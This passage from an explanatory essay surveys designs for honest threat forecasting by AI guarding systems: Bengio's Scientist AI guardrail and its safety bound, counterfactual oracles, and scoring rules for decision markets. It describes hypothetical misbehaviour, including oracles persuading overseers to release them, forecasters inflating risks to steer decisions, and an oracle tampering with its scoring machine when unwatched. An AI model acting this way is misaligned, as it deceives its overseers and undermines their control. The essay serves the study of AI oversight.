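Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a line. Within limits, forecasting that it will move right makes that more likely, so a predictor could steer the marker while remaining perfectly accurate. A predictor with a goal might steer it towards +5 from both sides. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot, because left and right are mirror images here and any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the symmetries of the situation, and real threats are rarely so symmetrical. They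 concede that consequence invariance is difficult to test from a predictor's behaviour.

### The guardrail

Even an honest answer can be dangerous to give out, so the scaffold checks each one before releasing it. The designers choose a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates its probability if the system releases the answer and if it abstains. The scaffold compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

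Δ = log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld)

If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. A negative Δ counts as zero.

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that telling the user so would lead to serious harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, a figure added here for illustration, Δ would be about 3.7. Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. An answer that raised the chance of a catastrophe from 0.001% to 0.01% would count about as heavily as one that raised it from 1% to 9%.

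### The bound on dangerous predictors

Consequence-invariant training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit compared with always abstaining. They measure this over the whole deployment and according to the ideal posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count. Their main theorem is

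P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors are defined using bands of predictors with nearly equal training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If one in a trillion random predictors in the worst band were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

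The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad. Averaging over the bands gives the result. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the premises that R_shell and C_bad are small.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 crucial turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If one random predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number is so small because the example does. If a network learned one false generalization, such as that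 gradual manipulation is harmless, that could cause all 10,000 mistakes.

The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only through accidental correlations. High accuracy may itself be correlated with danger, because planning and pursuing subgoals may help a network to predict well, and a network that learned to do so might also acquire other goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to reveal its goals in its explanations or keep up a pattern of false answers, which training penalises. The penalty could be tiny if the network lied only about the few questions that mattered. They therefore require training to give at least a minimum weight to questions about harm.

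No one can directly calculate either factor in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that it is. The approach also needs the guardrail to be adequate when it uses the ideal posterior, because many individually acceptable releases might together pose a serious risk.

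### Hidden knowledge and other gaps

A predictor might contain knowledge that its answers leave out. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally rather than what a person would believe. The Explainer helps with knowledge the system can put into words, because the predictor's answers must fit the stated reasons. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could also contain knowledge it cannot express this way. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie, and that this is enough for safety.

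It may be enough for a guardrail, which can block an action when it is unsure, but it is less reassuring for a guardian. If the network contained evidence that a plot was real but couldn't reflect it in the forecast, the system might put the probability at 5% when it could have put it at 30%, and the guardian would not act.

The theorem also leaves out several problems that matter for threat estimates:

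- Honest mistakes from too little data or computing power are out of scope. These are the error e in the earlier toy model.
- The prior and the dataset have to be neutral. If a dataset contained every laboratory leak but only a tenth of the uneventful years, leaks would look about ten times as common as they are, unless the predictor also learned how people had chosen the records.
- The theorem covers only one predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether several remain safe when they interact.

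### Bounding the harm from an action

The Scientist AI gives a single probability that averages over many theories of the world. For safety decisions, a more cautious figure may be better. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where several theories fit the evidence equally well and one is right, but no one knows which. If an agent acts only when the risk is acceptable under the most pessimistic of these theories, the true risk must be acceptable too.

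Theories are not all equally plausible, so the most pessimistic one may be absurd. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues offer two ways to find a theory that is both cautious and plausible. The simpler way is to multiply each theory's probability given the evidence by the risk it predicts, then use the risk predicted by the theory with the highest product. If the observations are independent draws from an unchanging process, this predicted risk is never below the true risk after enough observations.

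An agent's own actions usually change what it observes next, so they also give a bound that doesn't need independent data. Rank the theories by weight and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Then use the highest risk predicted by any theory that remains. The true risk is at or below this figure at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

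α < δ × (the prior weight of the true theory)

This α is unrelated to the guardrail threshold above. The condition requires the true theory to have some prior weight, or the guarantee is empty. To be more certain, the designers must choose a smaller α and also keep less probable theories.

One experiment tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An agent learned by playing which arms paid best, but the machine exploded and ended the game if a payout exceeded a limit. With α close to zero, the cautious guardrail blocked almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. With α close to one, the guardrail blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the ordinary average over theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The first open question Bengio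 lists in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* is whether designers can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it.

### The same figure as a veto and as a trigger

An invented example shows why the answer matters so much for a guardian. A group says it has a dangerous pathogen, and the forecaster has four theories about it.

| Theory | Weight on the evidence | Risk of catastrophe | Weight × risk |
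|---|---|---|---|
| The group is bluffing | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| It has the pathogen but cannot grow it | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| It can grow the pathogen but not spread it well | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| It is ready to attack | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |

The average risk, which is the sum of the last column, is 4.2%. The theory with the highest product gives 20%. For the bound that allows for dependent data, α has to be below 0.005 if the designers want to be 95% sure and assume that the true theory had a prior weight of at least 10%. With α at 0.004, all four theories remain, and the cautious figure is 60%.

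Suppose first that these figures describe the risk of letting a laboratory resume an experiment, and that a guardrail blocks anything above 5%. The guardrail would allow the experiment if it used the average, but block it if it used either cautious figure. If the more pessimistic theories are wrong, blocking the experiment would cancel or delay it unnecessarily.

Suppose these figures describe the risk from the group if nothing is done to stop it, and the guardian gains more authority when the reported risk reaches 10%. The average of 4.2% is too low to release the guardian, but both cautious figures are high enough. If a released guardian would certainly stop the group but has an 8% chance of causing an equally serious catastrophe, releasing it raises the overall risk from 4.2% to 8%. The forecaster has been honest about every theory and has nothing to gain. The threat is inflated only because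 the forecaster reported a ceiling on the risk as if it were an estimate.

A guardian also watches many threats at once. For almost any of them, some theory with 1% of the weight will predict disaster, so a guardian that relied on the cautious figure might never lose its extra authority. The guardrail that blocked nearly every arm of the slot machine had the same fault, but the only harm there was that the agent won less.

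The same calculation is more useful to overseers if they keep both its lowest and highest figures. With the same 95% confidence, the true risk is at least the lowest figure among the remaining theories, which is 1% here. Requiring this lowest figure to pass the trigger would be as unwise as acting on the lowest of several forecasts. But when the range runs from 1% to 60% around an average of 4.2%, overseers have good reason to find out whether the group is bluffing before they release anything. They should base the trigger on the average and use the cautious figure to veto particular actions by the guardian.

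### Applying the safety proof to a guardian

Bengio and colleagues state that their framework assumes abstaining is the conservative choice, and that cases where abstaining is risky need separate analysis. A guardian AI is one of these cases because it is meant for situations where doing nothing may be disastrous.

Overstating the threat loosens the guardrail as well as raising the guardian's authority. Suppose that an action by the guardian has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that the risk without it is 3%. Δ is about 1.3, and a strict guardrail would block the action. If the predictor mistakenly puts the risk without the action at 30%, Δ falls below zero and the guardrail allows it. Using a cautiously high figure for the risk of doing nothing would have the same effect, so only the risk of the action should be estimated cautiously.

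The argument that dangerous predictors are rare is also much weaker here. The chatbot's guardrail had to make thousands of mistakes in the same direction to cause the harm in question, while a guardian with a trigger may need to overestimate a threat only once. If one random predictor in a hundred would make that mistake, the share of dangerous predictors is 1% rather than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Designers could redefine H as "the guardian takes drastic action against a threat that isn't real", and the theorem would still hold, but R_shell might be far too large for the bound to be useful.

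The proof therefore gives a guardian's overseers little assurance against a single accidental overestimate of a threat. Contextualisation should reduce one source of these errors by separating alarming claims from alarming facts, but how much it helps would have to be measured.

### Progress and criticism

LawZero has published little evidence on that question so far. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction in November.

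*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the proposal neglects the consequences of success and would suffer the same alignment failures as AI agents. That objection carries some weight for guardian AI, because a predictor joined to a guardian is part of a system that acts, and the proof does not cover such systems. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that critics also expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice than on paper, and think the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so fast, with so much money spent on it.

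Being late would hurt a commercial product more than a guardian's forecaster, because a government could pay for the forecaster even if no company wanted it. But the forecaster would still have to predict threats from the most capable AI systems of its day. Keeping up with those systems is expensive because the design calls for training the predictor from scratch. A predictor built from an existing language model might inherit that model's habits. However, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing model with their data and objective as an experiment.

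LawZero's first product will likely be more modest. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. It would serve as a veto, the use that best suits both the safety theorem and the cautious bound.

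## Counterfactual oracles: scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

Unlike the Scientist AI, which learns nothing from what happens after people use its forecasts, a counterfactual oracle learns from later outcomes, but only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody has read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed it for the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from confinement. An ordinary oracle that valued its release would give such an answer, whatever the question.

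### How the reward works

Each round has five steps:

1. The overseers ask about a quantity F that a machine can look up later. For a threat, F is 1 if the catastrophe happens by the stated date and 0 if it does not.
2. The oracle records its answer, o.
3. A random device that the oracle can neither predict nor influence decides whether to erase the answer. It does so with a small probability, say 2%. This is the erasure event, E.
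4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule S.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure times its expected score when one happens. It can't change the probability, so it maximises the score, and a proper score is highest when the answer is the expected value of F given E. For a yes-or-no question, that is P(catastrophe | E), the probability of the catastrophe given that nobody reads the forecast.

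An unread forecast can't affect the outcome, so the outcome's probability is the same whatever the oracle answers. The oracle therefore has one best answer and no fixed points (self-fulfilling forecasts) to choose between. Writing a persuasive message can't increase its reward, because people read the message only after the reward has been set to zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show that the state of the actual world doesn't influence the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to manipulate that world.

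The design also removes the incentive, described earlier, to report an 8% risk as just above 10%. Only erased forecasts are scored, and they trigger no action, so the forecaster's best report is 8%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people did read it, a company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network learned only from the forecasts that nobody read, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the ones people read.

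The network's forecast of 6 correctly predicts what would happen if nobody responded, which is what a guardian's overseers need to know. An investor would call it a failure, because the forecast that comes true when people read it is 10.5.

### Which world the answer describes

If the guardian stays idle during erasures, P(catastrophe | E) is the unmitigated risk. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that risk forecasts in general should be self-negating prophecies, meaning that a good warning should turn out to be wrong once people act on it.

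Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, which is the wrong world for anyone who does. This is a serious problem for the founder in Heitzig's example, who asks how likely her startup is to succeed when her investors will also see the answer. It matters less to a guardian's overseers, who are asking about a world they hope to prevent.

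Heitzig would have the oracle report the smallest set of probabilities such that, whichever part of the set people act on, the resulting probability is also in it. In the earlier case of a guardian that acts on any forecast above 10% and so cuts a 30% risk to 3%, this rule gives {3%, 30%}. The attraction is that a fixed rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose. However, the set doesn't show which probability goes with which action, and the overseers need to know that.

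*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a later version of the counterfactual oracle that needs no reward function and can give two labelled forecasts. The first predicts the next observation in a sequence, assuming the oracle has just received a message announcing an erasure, which means nobody will read the forecast. Overseers can also ask for a second prediction without that assumption. The gap between the two is better treated as a warning that reading the forecast could change the outcome than as a measurement of how much, because the second prediction has all the usual problems of a forecast that people read.

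### Holding back

Even when nobody reads the forecast, the guardian can distort it by acting on other information. Suppose its own surveillance alerts it to half of all threats, and it then cuts the risk from 30% to 3%. The oracle's best answer would be 16.5%, so a guardian that gains authority only when the forecast reaches 20% would never get the authority it needed. The overseers can prevent this by leaving the guardian's authority at its lowest level whenever they erase a forecast. The guardian might still detect the danger, but it could do little about it.

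It would be harder to stop people from asking again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that overseers who lose one answer must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first may anticipate it. In the 30% case, if overseers always asked again and got a readable answer 98% of the time, a first oracle that expected the guardian to act on the second answer would forecast a risk of about 3.5%. But if the second oracle reasoned the same way and also forecast 3.5%, the guardian would stay idle and the risk would be 30%, so the forecast would again defeat itself.

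In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein think users would probably ask again, perhaps in different words, and that answers to related questions can reveal the hidden answer. If the oracle withholds the chance of a pandemic but forecasts how many hospital beds the country will need in June, the erasure has achieved little. An erasure should therefore cover a whole topic for a fixed period.

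Another precaution is to show a placeholder. Hudson and Treutlein suggest having the oracle predict a world in which a much simpler predictor has taken its place. Overseers could create this situation by replacing each erased forecast with the historical frequency of such events, without telling anyone. But people could then never be quite sure that a reassuring figure was a real forecast.

### What erasures cost

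Suppose the overseers ask 200 questions a year and erase 2% of the forecasts, and that the event in question happens 1% of the time if the guardian does nothing. They get four scored forecasts a year and can expect one unprevented event among them every 25 years. Across all 200 questions, the guardian faces about two real events a year, so most of these threats must be fairly modest.

After 25 years, the overseers have only 100 scored forecasts. If each event has a 1% chance of happening, there is about a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 19% chance that at most one happened. The overseers could therefore hardly use this record to detect a forecaster that was wrong by a factor of three.

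The shortage is worst for the forecasts that matter most, those high enough to make the guardian act. If five of the 200 forecasts are above the trigger, overseers will erase one such forecast every ten years on average. They will mostly erase forecasts too low for the guardian to have acted on.

Hospitals can do much better because they have so many patients. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) studied a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Treatment distorts the records of high-scoring patients, as with the sepsis model described earlier, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set. This is a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score, and doctors treat them as they would without it. If the group is too small, the next version of the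 score will be inaccurate, but enlarging the group leaves more women without the score's benefit. They used simulated data to estimate that the best size was 10,271 of about 400,000 pregnancies over five years.

That is 2.6%, close to the erasure rate in the guardian example. But at four scored forecasts a year, the guardian's overseers would need more than 2,500 years to collect as many cases.

According to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, patients who had a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute for a holdout set. One reason is that doctors don't choose at random whom to leave untreated. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that random selection makes a holdout set resemble a clinical trial. Similarly, a guardian's overseers can't replace erasures with threats the guardian happened to ignore.

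Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend holdout sets on ethical grounds too, because without them the score becomes less accurate for everyone. Their argument assumes that the harm of leaving someone without a score is finite. Where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, they accept that people must use a less accurate score. Many would find it similarly unacceptable to withhold even one forecast of a probable pandemic.

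### Spending the erasures carefully

The payments company Stripe faces a lower-stakes version of the same problem. Its software blocks payments that look fraudulent, so the company never learns whether the blocked payments really were fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes letting through a random 5% of the payments that the software would have blocked and counting each as 20. A better policy lets through more of the borderline payments and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of the most suspicious. Each payment let through then counts as 1 divided by its chance of getting through. Manapat compares this to a budget, such as $10,000 a month, for fraud that the company allows on purpose.

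A guardian's overseers could similarly erase high forecasts less often than low ones, but they would need Stripe's weights to keep the oracle honest. Suppose the chance of erasure is 2% for forecasts of 10% or lower and 0.1% for higher ones, and the oracle estimates the risk at 8%. Without weights, its expected Brier penalty is about 0.0015 if it reports 8% and about 0.00007 if it reports just over 10%, because overseers so rarely score the higher forecast. An oracle that maximised its expected reward would therefore exaggerate the risk. If the overseers weight each penalty by dividing it by the chance of erasure, the expected penalties become 0.0736 and 0.0740, so the oracle does better by reporting 8%.

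They could also erase only forecasts of threats that they can safely ignore for a while. For instance, they could hide a forecast of whether a disease cluster will pass 50 cases within three weeks, then show the guardian a new forecast when the three weeks are over. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow one erasure to cover many questions, with the scores added together. Hiding the forecasts for a single cluster could therefore test predictions of cases, hospital admissions and spread to other regions, although these would tend to be right or wrong together.

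The oracle has an incentive to be accurate only when the overseers might erase its forecast. If it knows that they would never hide a forecast of nuclear war, it gets zero reward for any answer about nuclear war, so it has no reason either to lie or to be accurate. Overseers could give even the worst threats a one in 10,000 chance of erasure. In theory, the weights would then restore the full incentive, but it would depend on an enormous reward given only after such an erasure, which would almost certainly never happen in training.

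In practice, the overseers would be assuming that skill at forecasting small threats carries over to large ones. There is little direct evidence about this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on particular risks. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so this record gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts where they disagree about a distant catastrophe. A good record of forecasting disease clusters would be better than none, but a pandemic that someone had designed to spread might not behave like any of those clusters.

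The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids withholding real warnings, because it erases answers only in the model world that the AI uses for planning. But the overseers then lose the real outcomes that would have shown whether the answers were good.

### Learning slowly

An oracle that started from nothing and learned from four cases a year would be useless. It should first be trained on historical data, then kept up to date using the erasures. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes roughly this design. The oracle keeps learning while in use from a random sample of its current questions, and the correct answers always come from a source that its forecasts could not have influenced.

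Hudson and Treutlein call oracles underspecified because several quite different ways of forecasting can fit the same training data. Nobody in the historical record reacted to the oracle's forecasts, so an oracle trained on that record might learn to predict either the world as it will be once people have read the forecast or the world as it would be if they hadn't. Both fit the data equally well. Randomly sampled erasures distinguish between the two, which historical data can't do. The random device also makes its choice after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't give careful answers for scoring and different ones for readers.

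### Caring about later rounds

The design assumes that the oracle is myopic, meaning it cares only about its reward in the current round. An oracle that also cared about later rounds could have a reason to exaggerate. For example, a more active guardian might make next year quieter and easier to forecast, or later copies of the oracle might face similar questions and benefit from its release.

Erasures make this kind of exaggeration very cheap. In the earlier toy model, a forecaster that gained b from each unit of reported risk overstated the risk by b/(2c), where c was the weight on accuracy. If overseers score only 2% of forecasts and people read the other 98%, the overstatement becomes

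0.98b / (2 × 0.02c)

which is 49 times as large. With c = 1, it previously took a stake of b = 0.2 to raise a 5% forecast to 15%. Now a stake of about 0.004 is enough. Overseers can multiply the scores by 50 to compensate, but that only brings back the original bias. The counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to make its own forecast come true, and it needs b to be zero for every other reason.

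It is uncertain whether training produces myopic oracles. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts a network to reduce its loss in the current round, so it should discourage giving up accuracy now for easier questions later. Other methods may not, such as a hypothetical procedure described in a comment under the forum post, which scrambles the network after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. Although this procedure scores each round separately, a network that goes a long time without being scrambled is likely to be one that arranges its own future successes. Overseers who replace their forecaster after each bad miss would be doing something similar.

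Hudson and Treutlein think myopia is quite likely necessary for a safe oracle and may well arise by default, but that nobody knows how to guarantee it. They also warn that even a myopic oracle, which cares only about its own round, might reason that its copies will decide as it does and so act for their joint benefit.

### Honest answers that still do harm

A counterfactual oracle would still need something like the Scientist AI's guardrail, because an answer can be unsafe to read even if the oracle has no incentive to manipulate people. An oracle still learning might also produce a dangerous message by chance. A random answer is extremely unlikely to be a persuasive plea for release, but it could plausibly be a badly wrong number.

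The automatic scoring system is another weak point, because a capable oracle might try to tamper with it during an erasure, when no person is looking. The forum post proposes a very simple system that only measures the distance between a stored forecast and an independently recorded outcome, but its author comes to doubt in the discussion below the post that this is enough. Training might produce an oracle whose goal is a low recorded error and which would break into the machine to get one. Such an oracle would look the same as an honest one until it had a chance to break in.

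A guardian's oracle can also underestimate risk without any bad intent, because some catastrophes would destroy the scoring system or put it under hostile control. If a nuclear war would wipe out the record, the oracle is scored only when there is no war, so its best forecast is 0%, whatever the real risk. Overseers could avoid this bias by asking about an earlier event that the scoring system would survive, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon in a regional conflict.

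### Two oracles together

A cautious overseer who adds a second counterfactual oracle to check the first may bring back the choice between fixed points that erasures were supposed to remove. This happens if a separate random device erases each oracle's answers, because each oracle then predicts a world in which people still read the other's forecast. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the effect of the other's, so the two forecasts are stable only when each is correct given the other. In the earlier bank run example, both oracles could forecast 10%, both 60% or both 90%.

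The result is stranger with a sharp trigger. Suppose again that the guardian can cut a 30% risk to 3%, and that it acts if either oracle's forecast is above 10%. This example ignores the rare occasions when both devices erase at once.

| | Oracle A | Oracle B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 30% | 3% |
| If the overseers erase it, the guardian reads | B's 3% | A's 30% |
| The guardian then | stays idle | acts |
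| Real risk | 30% | 3% |

Both forecasts are exactly right about the world in which nobody reads them, yet they differ by a factor of ten. The two oracles could be identical, and each could just as well have given the other's answer. The average of the two forecasts, 16.5%, is not accurate for either situation. This disagreement can arise without any lying or any coordination between the oracles.

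The remedy is for one random device to erase all forecasts of a threat at the same time. Both oracles should then forecast 30%. This is easy when one body runs both oracles, and much harder when they belong to rival companies or governments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) goes further and suggests having a predictor make forecasts for a world with no other powerful predictors, or one in which people ignore them all. It admits that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so a model given that second premise may infer that something odd is going on. It recommends that people actually commit to ignoring the predictions, which would make the premise less strange.

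It is enough for a guardian's overseers that the guardian's authority depends only on forecasts the common device can erase. If a company elsewhere publishes its own warning, governments and hospitals may respond to it, but that response is part of how the world normally behaves without the guardian, so the oracle's answer is still the unmitigated risk.

### Limiting what the oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, deals with harmful messages more directly. It can only choose from a short list of answers that its users have judged safe. A guardian's oracle might have to pick one of eight probabilities, from 0.1% to 90%, so it could not give an argument, a threat or a recipe.

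People always read the answer of an oracle that chooses from a short list, so its forecasts can still be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend this design for questions where reading the answer doesn't change which answer is best, which excludes questions about threats that a guardian might prevent. The design works better combined with a counterfactual oracle, because scoring only unread forecasts removes the reward for influencing the outcome, while the short list limits the damage from an answer that is dangerous by accident. But a short list doesn't prevent threat inflation, because one bit is enough to set off a guardian's trigger, and any useful list would have to include an answer like "above 10%".

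## Scoring rival forecasters against each other

Overseers deciding whether a guardian should intervene need to know the forecast risk both if it intervenes and if it holds back. The guardian will do only one of these, so the overseers can score only one of the forecasts. The forecaster can therefore use the unscored forecast to steer the overseers' decision.

### The forecast that nobody scores

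Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening if the guardian holds back and a 1% chance if it intervenes. Intervening would mean seizing laboratories in several countries, so the overseers allow it only when the forecast chance of catastrophe if the guardian holds back is above 25%. They reward the forecaster with the log score, a strictly proper rule in which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecast that gave the actual outcome a probability of 100% scores zero, and all others score less.

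An honest forecaster reports 20% and 1%. The guardian holds back, and the forecaster's expected score is

0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ −0.50

If the forecaster reports 30% and 1% instead, the guardian intervenes and the overseers score only the 1%:

0.01 ln 0.01 + 0.99 ln 0.99 ≈ −0.06

The forecaster has raised its score by bringing about the more predictable world. In the earlier example, it gave up a little accuracy to do this by reporting an 8% risk as just above 10%. Here, exaggerating the risk doesn't lower its score, even if it reports 90%, because once the guardian intervenes nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise.

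The same incentive can make a forecaster argue against a useful intervention. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes patients in intensive care who have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. An outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance, so the forecaster does best by claiming that extra care would push the risk above 90%, and the hospital then withholds it. A guardian's forecaster could likewise talk overseers out of an intervention that would cut the chance of catastrophe from near certainty to 50%.

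Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that overseers can't solve this by choosing a better symmetric scoring rule for a single forecaster. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it doesn't give extra reward for good news. If the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no such rule can guarantee both that the forecaster is honest about that action and that the action is really the best one. Boeken and colleagues have since proved a more general result of this kind. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which designs payments for advice written in ordinary language, has the same limit, because its guarantees don't hold when the decision maker always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen action.

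Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed an asymmetric rule in 2020 that can work. The expert chooses the action and receives a reward proportional to how good the outcome is. Hudson objects that someone would have to specify what counts as a good outcome, which is a large part of the problem of aligning AI. If a guardian's overseers left a harm from intervening out of that specification, it would not count against a recommendation to intervene.

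### Randomising the decision

Much of the theory concerns decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. The decision maker opens one betting market for each possible action and takes the action with the best predicted outcome. Bets on the other actions are cancelled, which again leaves those forecasts unscored.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, restore honesty by having the decision maker choose at random. If action a has probability d of being chosen, the forecaster's score for it is

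S = s / d

where s is any strictly proper score. This is the same weighting that Stripe uses for the suspicious payments it lets through. It makes the forecaster's expected score the sum of its expected scores for all the actions, however likely each is.

In the guardian example, the overseers might do what the forecasts recommend 95% of the time and the opposite 5% of the time. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.50 for the forecast about holding back and −0.06 for the one about intervening, for a total of about −0.556. Raising the reported risk of holding back to 30% still makes intervention more likely, but it lowers the expected total to about −0.582.

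Chen and colleagues also prove that every action must have some chance of being chosen. Suppose the guardian never holds back, and consider two forecasters who disagree only about what would happen if it did. Any given report earns them the same expected score, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief.

This condition would be terrible for a guardian's overseers, who would sometimes have to hold the guardian back when a pandemic is probable and sometimes send it to seize laboratories that threaten nobody. They could make these occasions very rare, but the most they might have to pay grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Chen and colleagues admit that even a manager choosing between two software developers could not credibly commit to risking hiring the slower one to get honest forecasts.

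In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) show how traders could buy and sell contracts in a decision market. Suppose the guardian has a 5% chance of holding back, and a contract pays $20 if it holds back and a catastrophe follows. If the risk of catastrophe when it holds back is 20%, the contract is worth 20 cents. Few people may want to hold it, because it pays nothing 99 times in 100. Buyers pay in advance, so nobody can default on a bad forecast.

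### Forecasting a proxy

Overseers can avoid randomising the guardian's decisions if they score forecasters on something those decisions can't change. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest a proxy, such as evidence that the decision maker holds but the forecasters haven't seen. For example, a guardian's overseers might have a sealed inspection report on a suspect laboratory and ask forecasters how likely the report is to be alarming. They could open the report and pay the forecasters whether or not the guardian acted.

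Wang and Pfeiffer tested this in a simulation where three learning agents and a decision maker each had a clue about one of two actions. Each clue was correct two thirds of the time. After about five million rounds, the decision maker chose as well as a statistical model that could see every clue.

If the decision maker has no evidence of its own, it can get some from an adviser in exchange for a share of its gains. It can also ask two people separately and reward them for agreeing, with a correction to stop them from always giving the same answer. Both versions fail if the people supplying the evidence collude with the forecasters. All the versions also assume that the clues are independent. If forecasters and inspectors relied on the same false rumour, they would confirm each other's mistake.

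A weak proxy also makes a threat estimate hard to check. Suppose an inspection report has a two-thirds chance of being alarming if a catastrophe is coming and a one-third chance if it isn't. A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% should forecast a 40% chance of an alarming report, and one who puts the risk at 30% should forecast about 43%. A ten-point exaggeration of the threat therefore changes the forecast that the overseers score by only about three points, and its Brier penalty shrinks to a ninth. The overseers also need to know how often inspections give false alarms to recover the threat estimate. Wang and Pfeiffer's simulated decision maker learned this from millions of outcomes, which a guardian's overseers would not have.

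### Deducting a known interest

A forecaster may also care which decision the overseers make, for reasons unrelated to its score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely, in a banquet hall. The town's weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to predict rain. Boutilier's remedy is to pay an ordinary proper score and subtract whatever the forecaster gains from the decision:

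payment = proper score − forecaster's benefit from the decision

If a guardian's forecaster values the guardian's release at 0.2, the overseers subtract 0.2 from its score whenever they release the guardian. The benefit and the deduction cancel, leaving the forecaster with only the proper score. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honest reporting optimal for a forecaster with a stake in the decision only if it equals a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from that decision.

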